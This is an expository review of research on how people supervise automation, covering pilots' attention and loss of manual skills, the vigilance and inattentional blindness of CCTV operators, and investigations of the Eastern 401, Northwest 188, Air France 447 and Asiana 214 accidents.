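At the higher level of automation, the flight management computer worked out when to descend. For example, an aircraft descending from 39,000 to 16,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute needs 11.5 minutes. At 300 knots it covers five nautical miles a minute, so it must start down about 58 nautical miles before the point where it has to be at 16,000 feet. At the lower level, the pilot made this estimate and entered each target altitude and speed, and the autopilot flew to them. Every two minutes the pilots said whether they were thinking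 about the task at hand, the flight more generally (planning ahead, for instance), or something unrelated, such as dinner.

| Situation when the researcher asked | Answers | Task at hand | Flight in general | Unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Lower automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| On course to meet the restriction | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
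| On course to miss it | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Not operating the automation | 101 | 24% | 51% | 25% |
| Operating the automation | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |

Pilots using the higher level of automation thought ahead more, as its designers had hoped, and did not daydream more. At both levels, unrelated thoughts were more common when the flight was going well. The experiment cannot show that automation caused the difference in thinking ahead, because the pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 answers came from the lower one. The link between smooth flights and unrelated thoughts agrees with Bainbridge's argument. If pilots' thoughts wander when things go well, making the automation work better will also make pilots more likely to think about something else.

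Pilots probably have more unrelated thoughts on real flights than these figures show. A New York arrival is short and demanding, and these pilots knew they were being evaluated. They may also have been reluctant to admit how often their minds had wandered. *Thoughts in Flight* mentions conversation as one remedy. In an earlier study, Casner found that even perfunctory talk between pilots about where they were and where they were going reversed the loss of awareness that came with automated navigation.

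### Looking at a mode without understanding it

Altitude is easy to monitor because every pilot understands it, but the autopilot's modes are harder. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used eye tracking to study how pilots watch these modes. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two airlines each flew a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. *What's it doing now?* (2000), a presentation Mumaw gave before the results were ready, describes the difficulties the researchers planted. Air traffic control changed the runway, altitudes and route, which forced pilots to restore the automatic modes they wanted. At several points the researchers also made the display show a false mode.

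The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was in use, or to notice when the automation changed modes on its own.

Looking more often would have solved only part of the problem. In one test, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode that would keep it at cruising altitude when it should have begun its descent. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots corrected this in time. Nine of the other 16 looked directly at the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend, and they did not understand why.

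A pilot who looks at the wrong mode and leaves it alone may be experiencing inattentional blindness, which means failing to see something in plain view because attention is on something else. Or the pilot may read the mode correctly but not know what it will make the aircraft do. The 2007 study found gaps in pilots' understanding of the more complex modes, so this second explanation must account for some of the failures. Mumaw had already warned that airline training taught pilots how to operate the automation but not enough about why each mode exists and when to use it. He also criticised the cockpit layout, in which pilots choose a mode on one panel and have to confirm it on a separate display.

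A brighter signal might alert a pilot who has overlooked a mode change, but it won't help one who misunderstands the mode. Boeing's displays briefly draw a green box around a new mode, but pilots still miss 30 to 40 per cent of these highlighted changes, according to Boeing research cited in AeroSafety World (2008). Most of these misses are probably harmless because the aircraft is usually changing to the mode the crew intended, which also gives pilots little reason to check.

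Some researchers hope to use eye tracking in the cockpit to detect problems as they happen. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* reports that software could tell the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring with 97 per cent accuracy, mainly by how often and how long each looked at a steering task. The article suggests that an automated assistant could take over the radio when the pilot flying becomes overloaded. But it is much easier to recognise who is steering than whether the other pilot has understood the autopilot's mode. A pilot can stare at a display while listening to the radio or thinking about something else, and can also notice a moving altitude scale without looking straight at it. Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, above all whether the pilot takes the right action.

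Most eye-tracking research has followed the pilot flying. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, notes that very little has examined the pilot monitoring or the crew as a whole, although accident investigators often criticise both pilots' monitoring. We therefore know less about how two pilots divide the monitoring than about where the pilot flying looks.

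### Taking over from the automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether years of supervising automation had weakened the skills pilots need to deal with a failure once they notice it. They used the same 16 pilots who made the altitude callouts, this time as pilot flying.

The 16 pilots flew fairly well by hand. They flew first with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and then by hand without one. On arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude once in 48 assignments with the autopilot and ten times in 96 by hand. The difference was not statistically significant, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. The pilots controlled speed least well when they had to abandon a landing and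 climb away, when they were more than 10 knots off in 14 of 64 cases. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with hand-flying. Without the flight management computer and its map, they could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it. But four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, and seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the navigation without a significant error.

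The researchers also introduced three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns the crew. First, an altimeter began to lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When a heading indicator failed, 15 pilots noticed and nine worked out the cause. Finally, all the airspeed displays gave the same false reading. Every pilot noticed, yet 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times before they resolved the problem. In these tests, pilots usually noticed a fault but had more trouble finding its cause and keeping the aircraft safe in the meantime.

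Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think these pilots had stopped following what the automation was doing, and so had fallen out of practice at doing it themselves. This is plausible, but nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so some may have been less attentive or less able from the beginning.

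In an older experiment, reported in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (1971), Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months and then tested the same pilots again. The pilots retained their ability to control the aircraft well if they had learned it thoroughly, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated substantially. Casner and his colleagues found the same division, although airline pilots on automated flights are still working in the cockpit and can keep checking what the computer does if they choose.

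### Whether hand-flying really erodes

For *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, following a radio beam to the runway without a flight director. The sample included captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or years since flight school.

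A smaller study by some of the same researchers, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days and the first officers 16.6. The autopilot failed during an early-morning approach to Munich, and each pilot had to land by hand. Seven captains (26 per cent) and two first officers (7 per cent) strayed further from the beam than licensing rules allow. Over the whole approach, the captains' typical deviation was more than twice that of the first officers.

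These groups differed in more than practice. The captains were 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Their recent training sessions had concentrated on decisions, while the first officers' sessions had included hand-flying. The 2016 study partly addresses this problem by including both ranks in each fleet, and the type of fleet was still the strongest predictor. But the study cannot fully separate the effect of practice from that of aircraft type.

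These results differ from those of Casner and his colleagues largely because the two groups recruited pilots differently and measured different things. Casner's pilots were volunteers, while the airline scheduled almost all of the pilots in the Munich experiment to take part as a normal duty. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that volunteers tend to be more skilled. Casner's group also counted only large errors, such as a needle that had moved all the way to the end of its scale, while Haslbeck's group recorded deviation continuously, which reveals a loss of precision long before it becomes a large error.

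The studies also made different comparisons. Casner's group tested only Boeing 747 pilots and compared each pilot's performance with and without automation, so it had no comparison group with much more recent practice. Its results are also less reassuring than "mostly intact" suggests, since two of the 16 pilots strayed completely off the vertical guidance in one of the hand-flown approaches, though they noticed at once and broke off the landing. Most airline pilots can probably still fly an approach by hand, but less precisely if they seldom do it. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence when they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation.

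Practice is the obvious remedy, but the two kinds of skill need different practice. For hand-flying, Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend extra training for long-haul crews, or schedules that let them fly short routes as well. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) cites research suggesting that pilots with a lot of hand-flying experience in small aircraft often have stronger basic skills when they move to automated cockpits. Some of that advantage may reflect who chooses to fly small aircraft.

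Diagnosing faults is harder to practise, because the next failure may be one nobody has rehearsed. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. These seven handled the three planted failures no better than the pilots who had no such practice. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures, which would teach pilots how to recognise those failures but not how to investigate new ones.

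## Experiments with many camera pictures at once

A camera operator has to notice incidents that can begin in any picture and may look much like the ordinary movement around them, whereas a pilot in a simulator knows which displays matter and what each should show. Experimenters have studied how many pictures one person can cover and what people miss in a picture they are looking at directly.

### Dividing attention between pictures

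The psychologists Tickner and Poulton ran some of the earliest experiments of this kind, on watching a prison by television. In their 1972 experiment, 65 observers watched 16 or 24 screens for an hour. They had to pick out 12 suspicious incidents from 72 other movements.

A year later, Tickner and Poulton used pictures with a lot of movement. Observers detected 84 per cent of the staged incidents with nine pictures and 64 per cent with 16, according to *The Human Ceiling*, a paper from Ambient.ai, which sells software for monitoring cameras and so has an interest in showing that people do this badly. If incidents are equally common in every picture, an observer with nine pictures catches 0.84 × 9 = 7.6 pictures' worth of incidents, while an observer with 16 catches 0.64 × 16 = 10.2, about a third more. Each of the extra seven pictures adds less than half as much as each of the first nine.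 A prison that must not miss a single escape should therefore give each officer fewer pictures, though a town that would otherwise leave some cameras unwatched may do better with more.

The observers also did better than they would have by looking at each picture in strict rotation. With strict rotation, going from nine pictures to 16 would have cut detection to about 47 per cent, which is nine-sixteenths of its earlier level.

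Peripheral vision helps an observer most when there is little movement on the screens. If nearly every picture is still, anything that moves attracts attention, and the observer only has to decide whether it matters. In busy street scenes, movement is too common to show where to look. Published guidelines allow for this by recommending at most 16 pictures per operator, or nine if they contain a lot of movement. An incident's length and its size on the screen should also affect how easily an operator notices it. In *How Many Camera Views Can Be Effectively Monitored?*, a discussion on the security equipment website IPVM, one contributor points out that a truck parking in front of a camera is easy to notice and a man running past is hard to notice.

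Peripheral vision is of limited use for watching many pictures at once. People can recognise the general type of a scene, such as a street or a car park, when it is far off to one side. Potter and Fox (2009) concluded that people can do this for up to four scenes at once, with some loss of accuracy. But when VanRullen and colleagues (2004) showed up to 16 scenes together, people did no better than chance with more than eight. Recognising a theft is harder than recognising a car park, so an operator will usually have to look straight at a theft to recognise it.

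Operators therefore have to choose where to look. Hodgetts and colleagues (2018) found that even novices watching six pictures began to favour some of them without being told to. This is sensible in a city, because crime is concentrated in a few places. Sherman and colleagues (1989) found that 3 per cent of addresses in Minneapolis accounted for half of the calls that police responded to. Favouring some pictures helps much less in an experiment that spreads incidents evenly across them, so such experiments may understate how well an operator who knows the area can do.

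### Missing someone in plain view

People can also miss an event in a single picture that fills the screen. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) tested 84 infantry soldiers who monitored security cameras as part of their duties, and 87 students and university staff who had never monitored them. Participants imagined they were responsible for the security of an outdoor area and described anything threatening aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground.

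The film showed an alley where four people pushed one another, appeared to deal drugs and stole a bicycle within 50 seconds. About 30 seconds in, a woman walked into the back of the scene, looked straight at the camera and left after nine seconds in view. In one version she put a suspicious parcel on the ground, and in the other she wore a pirate costume with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder. The researchers had already asked 20 other people to look for her in the film, and all 20 found her.

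The 171 participants did not know the woman would appear, and 66 per cent failed to report her correctly in a questionnaire after the film. They missed the pirate more often (79 per cent) than the woman with the parcel (55 per cent). Each percentage below comes from 20 to 22 people.

| Participants | Parcel, 2-minute film | Parcel, 43-minute film | Pirate, 2-minute film | Pirate, 43-minute film |
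| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers who missed her | 57% | 64% | 71% | 80% |
| Novices who missed her | 59% | 41% | 73% | 91% |

Näsholm and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to what people were prepared to see. Someone looking for security threats is ready for an abandoned parcel but not for a pirate. The woman with the parcel also bent down, which might have made her more noticeable, but the researchers doubt that this matters much. They cite an experiment by Simons and Chabris in which people counted basketball passes while someone in a gorilla suit walked through the game. About half of the viewers noticed the gorilla when it stopped to thump its chest, and 42 per cent did when it simply walked through.

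The size of the effect depends heavily on what counts as noticing. Some participants had seen somebody but described her wrongly, in one case as "a man with a saxophone". When the researchers accepted any mention of a person in the background, the share who missed her fell from 66 to 39 per cent. The share was 54 per cent for the pirate and 24 per cent for the parcel. A vague impression could be useful to an operator who can zoom in and look again, but a guard told to look for a man with a saxophone would not know to check a parcel.

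What participants said during the film better reflects an operator's job, because a colleague on the ground can act only on what the operator reports. By this measure, 80 per cent failed to identify the woman and 57 per cent never mentioned her. When any mention of her counted, the parcel made little difference, with 54 per cent leaving out the woman who carried it and 60 per cent leaving out the pirate. Some participants may have noticed her but kept describing the quarrel, since it is hard to report two things at once.

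That would often be the right choice. The people in the foreground were committing crimes, and the participants rarely missed them. The researchers excluded only five of the original 176 people for saying nothing about the main incident. The experiment therefore shows that someone following one incident can easily miss a second, even in the same picture, but not that camera watchers miss two-thirds of what happens in front of them. An operator responsible for many pictures is presumably even more likely to miss a second incident on another screen, and a thief could exploit this by staging a distraction.

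People also miss events away from screens. Chabris and colleagues asked people to run behind a man and count how often he touched his head. The route passed a staged fight, which 65 per cent of the runners missed at night and 44 per cent missed in daylight.

### Longer watches and experienced operators

Näsholm and colleagues expected people to miss the woman more often after a long watch. The longer film began with 42 minutes of an almost empty alley, through which 17 people walked. Of the participants who saw it, 68 per cent missed her, compared with 65 per cent of those who saw the short film. With about 85 people in each group, a difference of less than roughly 14 percentage points could not be clearly distinguished from chance.

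The order of events matters more than the sample size here. In both films, the quarrel began half a minute before the woman appeared, so anyone whose attention had drifted while the alley was empty had time to become alert again, and then had something to concentrate on. A parcel left in an otherwise empty alley after 42 minutes would test the vigilance decrement better.

Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, tested novices and two kinds of professional operator, generalists and specialists, for more than an hour. Participants detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Novices and generalists got worse over time, while specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved.

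The many false alarms suggest that participants had trouble telling the targets from innocent behaviour, and were not merely reluctant to report them. Training on examples of the target behaviour might therefore help more than encouraging people to report doubtful cases.

A smooth average decline can also hide people whose attention comes and goes. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* describes a 90-minute test in which 42 operators and 31 novices watched security footage from heavy industry. Participants moved in and out of engagement and managed their attention in different ways. A fixed limit on watching time will therefore come too late for some people and be unnecessary for others. *An Eye Tracking Study on Vigilance Decrements in Closed Circuit Television Monitors* describes a goal of using eye movements to detect a decline early and inform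 the operator.

Picture quality may also affect how quickly people get worse at spotting threats. Parasuraman and colleagues, cited by Näsholm's group, asked people to judge whether someone was reaching for a gun or a hairdryer. Detection declined over time when the images were degraded, but not when they were clear. If this holds in control rooms, replacing a poor camera would help an operator most towards the end of a long watch.

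The evidence on experience seems contradictory. Näsholm's soldiers missed the woman about as often as the novices did, while Donald's specialists kept up their performance better than the generalists. One reason may be that the soldiers had little experience. The researchers conservatively estimated that the soldiers had monitored cameras for an average of 250 hours, which a full-time operator would reach in about seven weeks. They had also learned the job at military sites, and Näsholm and colleagues suggest that knowing what to look for there may not help in a civilian alley.

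Other experiments support the idea that the kind of experience a person has matters. Memmert found that people who had played basketball for more than ten years were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla among the players. But expertise only partly prevents people from missing unexpected objects. When Drew, Võ and Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans, 83 per cent of experienced radiologists and all of the untrained participants missed it while searching for nodules.

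Donald's specialists could have done better for reasons other than practice, since employers may select and motivate specialists differently. Even so, an employer choosing between two operators should probably prefer one who has watched for the same kind of theft at the same kind of site over one with more years of experience watching unrelated cameras.

Training may also make operators slower to respond. SEN News' *Trained CCTV Operators Delay Decisions for Accuracy* describes research by Christina Howard of Nottingham Trent University and colleagues, who suggest that trained operators watch an event for longer to reduce ambiguity and avoid false alarms. A few more seconds may help an operator judge an argument that is slowly becoming a fight, but could be too long a delay when someone is about to climb onto a railway line.

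### Arranging the pictures on the wall

Control rooms once gave each camera its own monitor, so a new camera's picture went wherever there was space on the wall. Software can now put any picture anywhere, which makes it much easier to test different arrangements.

Several design guides recommend arranging pictures by geography, so that pictures from neighbouring cameras appear next to each other. An operator could then follow a suspect from one street to the next without searching the whole wall. Two teams tested this with six pictures, one in 2008 and the other in 2011. The second team reported that changing the layout made the task more efficient. But psychologists who reviewed both sets of experiments in 2021 found no benefit from geographical grouping in accuracy or reaction time, either for tracking suspects or for detecting suspicious behaviour. Six pictures are quick to search in any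 arrangement, so the experiments do not rule out a benefit on a much larger wall.

The same psychologists tried grouping pictures by type of scene instead, reasoning that particular crimes happen in particular kinds of place. Daytime car thieves, for example, often steal from car parks, which may be scattered across a city. Grouping by type puts the pictures of these car parks together, whereas a geographical layout separates them. A control room in Manchester that the police share with a car park company already groups its pictures by type.

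The researchers used 27 still pictures of three types, taken from police cameras in a Scottish city. Participants briefly saw one of the pictures and then had to find it in the full set. To show they had found it, they reported whether a small letter in its corner was a T or an L. The pictures kept the same positions throughout each block of trials, as they would in a control room.

People found the picture faster when the researchers had grouped the pictures by type. Participants who knew where each type would appear benefited with or without gaps between the pictures, but those who did not know about the grouping benefited only when there were gaps. Modern video walls usually show pictures edge to edge, so a manager who regroups them should tell the operators. In a third experiment, participants had to find one type of scene more often than the others. Grouping helped even more with this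 type, and there was no statistical evidence that it slowed the search for the rarer ones.

These results apply most directly to an operator who has to bring up a particular place quickly after a radio call. Even then the match is imperfect, because a police officer on the radio describes the place in words instead of showing the operator a picture. The experiment also had no incidents for participants to discover, so it does not show whether grouping by type would help with continuous supervision.

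### The 20-minute and 95 per cent claims

Claims circulate in the security industry that an operator's attention collapses after 20 minutes and that operators miss up to 95 per cent of activity after 22 minutes.

The 20-minute claim goes back at least to Mary Green's 1999 guide to school security. Green referred to experiments that Sandia National Laboratories had run for the US Department of Energy 20 years earlier, in which people watched one or more monitors for particular events for several hours a day. After 20 minutes, she wrote, most people's attention had fallen "to well below acceptable levels". She did not define an acceptable level, give detection rates or the number of participants, or cite a report.

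Later writers have repeated the claim with more confidence than this justifies. *The Human Ceiling* cites the experiments as "NIJ/Sandia, 1999", which makes them look two decades newer than they were. It also cites Mackworth's work from 1948, but the detection rate in his experiment fell by only about 10 per cent after the first half-hour.

The claim is partly right, because laboratory studies find that most of the vigilance decrement happens early, but they do not find a sudden drop at 20 minutes. Green's advice is also sound without the 20-minute figure. She thought having scarce school staff watch corridors all day was a poor use of them. She recommended recording the pictures and watching live only for a good reason, such as a visitor asking to be let in at a locked door, or a lunch hour when thieves often broke into cars. *Alarm Assessment*, a set of slides on a Department of Energy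 website, gives similar advice. It rates the probability of detection as low when no sensor alerts the operator, and recommends such watching for short periods and a single area.

The origin of the 95 per cent figure is unclear. Security Buyer's *Editor's view* makes a similar claim, that operators fail to absorb over 90 per cent of information after 20 minutes. The article attributes this to research "quoted extensively on the web" but does not name the research.

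The 95 per cent figure fits the experiments badly. If incidents occurred at a steady rate and an operator caught all of them for 22 minutes but only 5 per cent after that, the operator would catch 40 per cent over an hour and 28 per cent over 90 minutes. Participants in the experiment by Donald and colleagues caught half of the targets in a session of more than an hour, although they were far from perfect at the start, and the specialists were improving by the end. In the experiment by Näsholm and colleagues, at least 94 per cent of the people who had just watched 42 minutes of an almost empty alley described the quarrel. They had only one picture to watch, but people who repeat the 95 per cent claim usually don't mention how many pictures there were.

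The word "activity" also makes the claim hard to interpret. In the prison experiment of 1972, 86 per cent of the movements were innocent. A perfect observer would have reported none of these, and might have forgotten most of them within minutes.

Such figures persist partly because few organisations measure their own operators. *Human Factors in Security*, by Speed, Woo and colleagues at Sandia itself, reports that evaluations of security systems often leave out the operator, although good methods for including operators exist. The UK Home Office took a more useful approach. It commissioned trials of how well people detect incidents and track suspects, and of what affects their performance, so that it could compare them with video analytics (Rankin, Cohen and colleagues, 2012, *CCTV Operator Performance Benchmarking*). Without such a comparison, a buyer cannot tell whether software that misses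 a third of incidents is worse than the existing operators.

### Staged incidents and short sessions

Experimenters have to stage many incidents to measure a detection rate. At the rate used in the 1972 prison experiment, an operator would see 96 suspicious incidents in an eight-hour shift. Real incidents are rarer on most cameras, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. But participants in these experiments usually cannot steer a camera, call a colleague or use years of knowledge about a particular street. Those abilities would raise the detection rate in a real control room, so it cannot be estimated by simply lowering the laboratory rate.

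The experimenter also decides in advance what counts as an incident. This makes scoring possible, but much of an operator's work is deciding whether something is an incident. A man waiting beside a parked car may be a thief or its owner. In an experiment, zooming in on him would count as a false alarm, but the operator who did so may well have done the job properly.

None of these sessions lasted longer than about 90 minutes, and the participants knew that researchers were testing them. They had no time to develop the habits that operators form over months of watching the same cameras. An operator who has never seen anything happen in a particular stairwell may gradually stop looking at it. That operator could perform excellently for the first hour of every shift and still leave the stairwell unwatched all year. Researchers cannot detect this in an experiment where every picture is new to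 the participants.

The scoring also doesn't account for how quickly a participant reports an incident. Any report made while the film is running counts as a success, whether it comes in the first second or the last. If a guard needs two minutes to reach the scene, the difference in value between an early report and a late one may be greater than the difference between a late report and a miss.

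## Crash investigations of supervised autopilots in aircraft and cars

An airline crew on an ordinary flight does not expect a test, unlike people in an experiment, and the aircraft's recorders preserve much of what the pilots said and did. In four well-documented flights that went wrong, one crew was busy with a faulty light, another was absorbed in a private conversation, a third had to take over without warning, and a fourth did not realise that the automation had stopped controlling the speed.

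### Eastern 401: a burned-out light

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was about to land at Miami when the green light confirming that the nose wheel was down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) reconstructs the next six minutes almost to the second.

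The first officer removed the light's cover, then jammed it while trying to put it back. The captain sent the flight engineer into a compartment below the cockpit to look at the nose wheel directly. As he gave the order, the aircraft dipped and lost 100 feet, which nobody corrected for 30 seconds. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed the control wheel as he turned to speak. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of the aircraft's two autopilots was in use, switched off the altitude-holding mode but left the autopilot engaged. The only signs were a panel light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from the pilots' displays.

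About two minutes later, one of the pilots began to reduce engine power, probably because the aircraft was flying faster than he wanted. The aircraft began to descend because nothing was holding its altitude. A half-second tone sounded at 1,750 feet, 94 seconds before impact, and nobody mentioned it. The captain and first officer were still discussing the light. An airline maintenance specialist who had been sitting behind them soon went below to help the flight engineer.

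A controller in Miami came close to preventing the crash. About half a minute before impact, his radar display showed the flight at 900 feet. He knew the display could be wrong for up to three sweeps, so he asked only how things were "comin' along out there". The crew said they would like to turn back, and he cleared them to do so. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The crash killed 101 people, including two who died of their injuries more than a week later.

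The NTSB found nothing wrong with the aircraft before impact except two burned-out bulbs in the nose-wheel light. The altimeters had shown the descent throughout, but the captain had not made sure that one pilot was always watching the instruments. The autopilot had switched into a mode that airline rules prohibited pilots from using, so they had had little chance to learn how light a push could change the flight path.

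The crew's behaviour looks more like the complacency that Parasuraman found in people who had other work to do. The vigilance decrement explains the crash poorly, since the autopilot had been on for only six minutes. Ten years before Bainbridge's paper, the NTSB warned that crews would rely more on automatic equipment as it became more dependable.

### Northwest 188: a conversation about schedules

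On 21 October 2009, a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 carrying 144 passengers flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet. Both pilots later said that neither had fallen asleep. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* traces the incident to a radio call about two hours into the flight, when a controller told the crew to change frequency. The first officer read the new frequency back correctly but never finished selecting it on the radio. The captain, who might have caught the mistake, was probably in the toilet at the time.

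When the captain returned, the two discussed the airline's confusing new system for choosing work schedules. They opened their laptops, against airline policy, and the first officer explained how the system worked. The captain thought the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes, but the aircraft was out of radio contact for about an hour and 17 minutes.

Several displays could have alerted the pilots. The airline's dispatchers sent eight text messages, which made an indicator blink but produced no sound. At least nine more messages about the aircraft's position appeared as it approached Minneapolis without landing data in its computer. About 12 minutes before the pilots called a controller again, the autopilot switched from following the programmed route to holding a heading. The pilots noticed nothing until a flight attendant called to ask when they would land.

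The controllers had lost track of the flight too. Aircraft fell out of contact up to several times in a controller's shift, usually briefly, and the NTSB thought this had made controllers complacent. Two controllers took over during a shift change without learning that the flight had never checked in. Nearly 30 minutes passed before anyone identified it as out of contact, although controllers were supposed to consider treating an aircraft as suspicious after five minutes.

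This crew neglected the flight for much longer than the Eastern crew did, but nobody was hurt because the autopilot kept the aircraft at a safe altitude. How serious a lapse is depends at least as much on what the aircraft does during it as on how long it lasts. A louder message alert would probably have ended this lapse much sooner, since a single call from the cabin was enough to end it.

### Air France 447: a sudden takeover

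The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were paying attention when their emergency began. In the early hours of 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left to rest. The two co-pilots had warned the cabin crew about turbulence and turned slightly left of the route. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the 2012 report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. (In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, by contrast, an automatic system kept acting on a faulty sensor.)

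The crew now had an aircraft with working engines and controls but false speed readings. They needed to keep the nose angle and thrust at suitable settings until the readings recovered, which took 29 seconds on the left-hand display. But the pilot flying made large control movements to stop the aircraft rolling, and raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and slowed.

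A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The remedy was to lower the nose, but the pilot flying kept raising it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The recording ended 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

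The displays made it harder to work out what was wrong. The crew saw messages that the autopilot had disconnected and some automatic protections were gone, but none identified the airspeed as the cause. The flight director's guidance bars vanished and reappeared several times and may have encouraged the pilot flying to keep the nose up.

The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response to a stall, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it.

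The pilot monitoring was partly effective. He announced the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds, noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. A minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, he took control without clearly saying so, and his colleague took it back almost immediately. Neither co-pilot had trained in flight for false airspeed readings or for hand-flying at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning.

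Other crews had made similar mistakes, so blaming the crash on two unusually poor pilots would be too simple. The BEA reviewed earlier incidents in which crews lost their airspeed readings, and found that they had often failed to apply the right procedure and had tended to dismiss stall warnings as false. Casner's experienced pilots made a similar mistake with false airspeeds in the simulator. The BEA concluded that the aircraft's safety had depended on the assumption that crews would first steady the flight path and then quickly identify the fault. This crew lost control of the flight path so early that they never reached the right procedure.

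### Asiana 214: a misunderstood mode

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather, too high to land normally. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* explains how the pilots lost track of their speed. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode that steers towards an altitude set by the crew, but they had set one above them, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and an observer in the cockpit all missed the change.

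The crew nearly restored the automatic speed control without knowing they had lost it. According to slides from the NTSB, switching off both pilots' flight directors would have made the autothrottle control the speed again. The pilot flying called for "flight director off", but the two flight directors were never off at the same time. Some pilots habitually switched both off and on again during another type of approach, but the aircraft's manuals did not mention this practice.

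At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700, its engines were at idle, and its speed had been dropping fast. A pilot who glanced only at the airspeed would have found nothing wrong, because at that moment it was exactly right, at 137 knots. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon an approach that was not stable by this height, but they continued and omitted the callouts due at 500 feet.

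At that rate of descent, an aircraft falls from 500 feet to 200 in 15 seconds. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow. At 90 feet and 110 knots, the pilot monitoring, an instructor, called "speed" and added full power, but it was too late to climb away. The aircraft struck a sea wall, and three passengers died.

The NTSB blamed the crew for mishandling the descent and monitoring airspeed poorly, and cited fatigue, a heavy workload and reliance on automation as contributing factors. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not adequately explained the autothrottle. Earlier eye-tracking research had found similar gaps in pilots' understanding of automation modes.

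These crews needed different kinds of help. A longer altitude alert might have saved Eastern 401, but the Air France pilots heard a stall warning for 54 seconds and never mentioned it. The Asiana pilots would have been helped more by an autothrottle that could not stop controlling the speed without alerting them, or by an early warning that the speed was falling.

### How common these problems are

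The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), from a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry, drew on 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and observers' records from more than 9,000 ordinary flights. The group included regulators, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and researchers, among them Nadine Sarter, who led the 2007 eye-tracking study. According to the Associated Press, pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the automated controls in more than 60 per cent of the accidents and 30 per cent of the major incidents.

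The group found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and hesitated to intervene, and that they still confused autopilot modes 17 years after an FAA report had identified the problem. Pilots also made mistakes when entering data into flight computers, and the other pilot did not always catch them. Pilots skipped standard procedures partly because nothing bad seemed to happen when they did. The group recommended practice in hand-flying and, in the longer term, fewer and simpler modes with clearer indications of mode changes.

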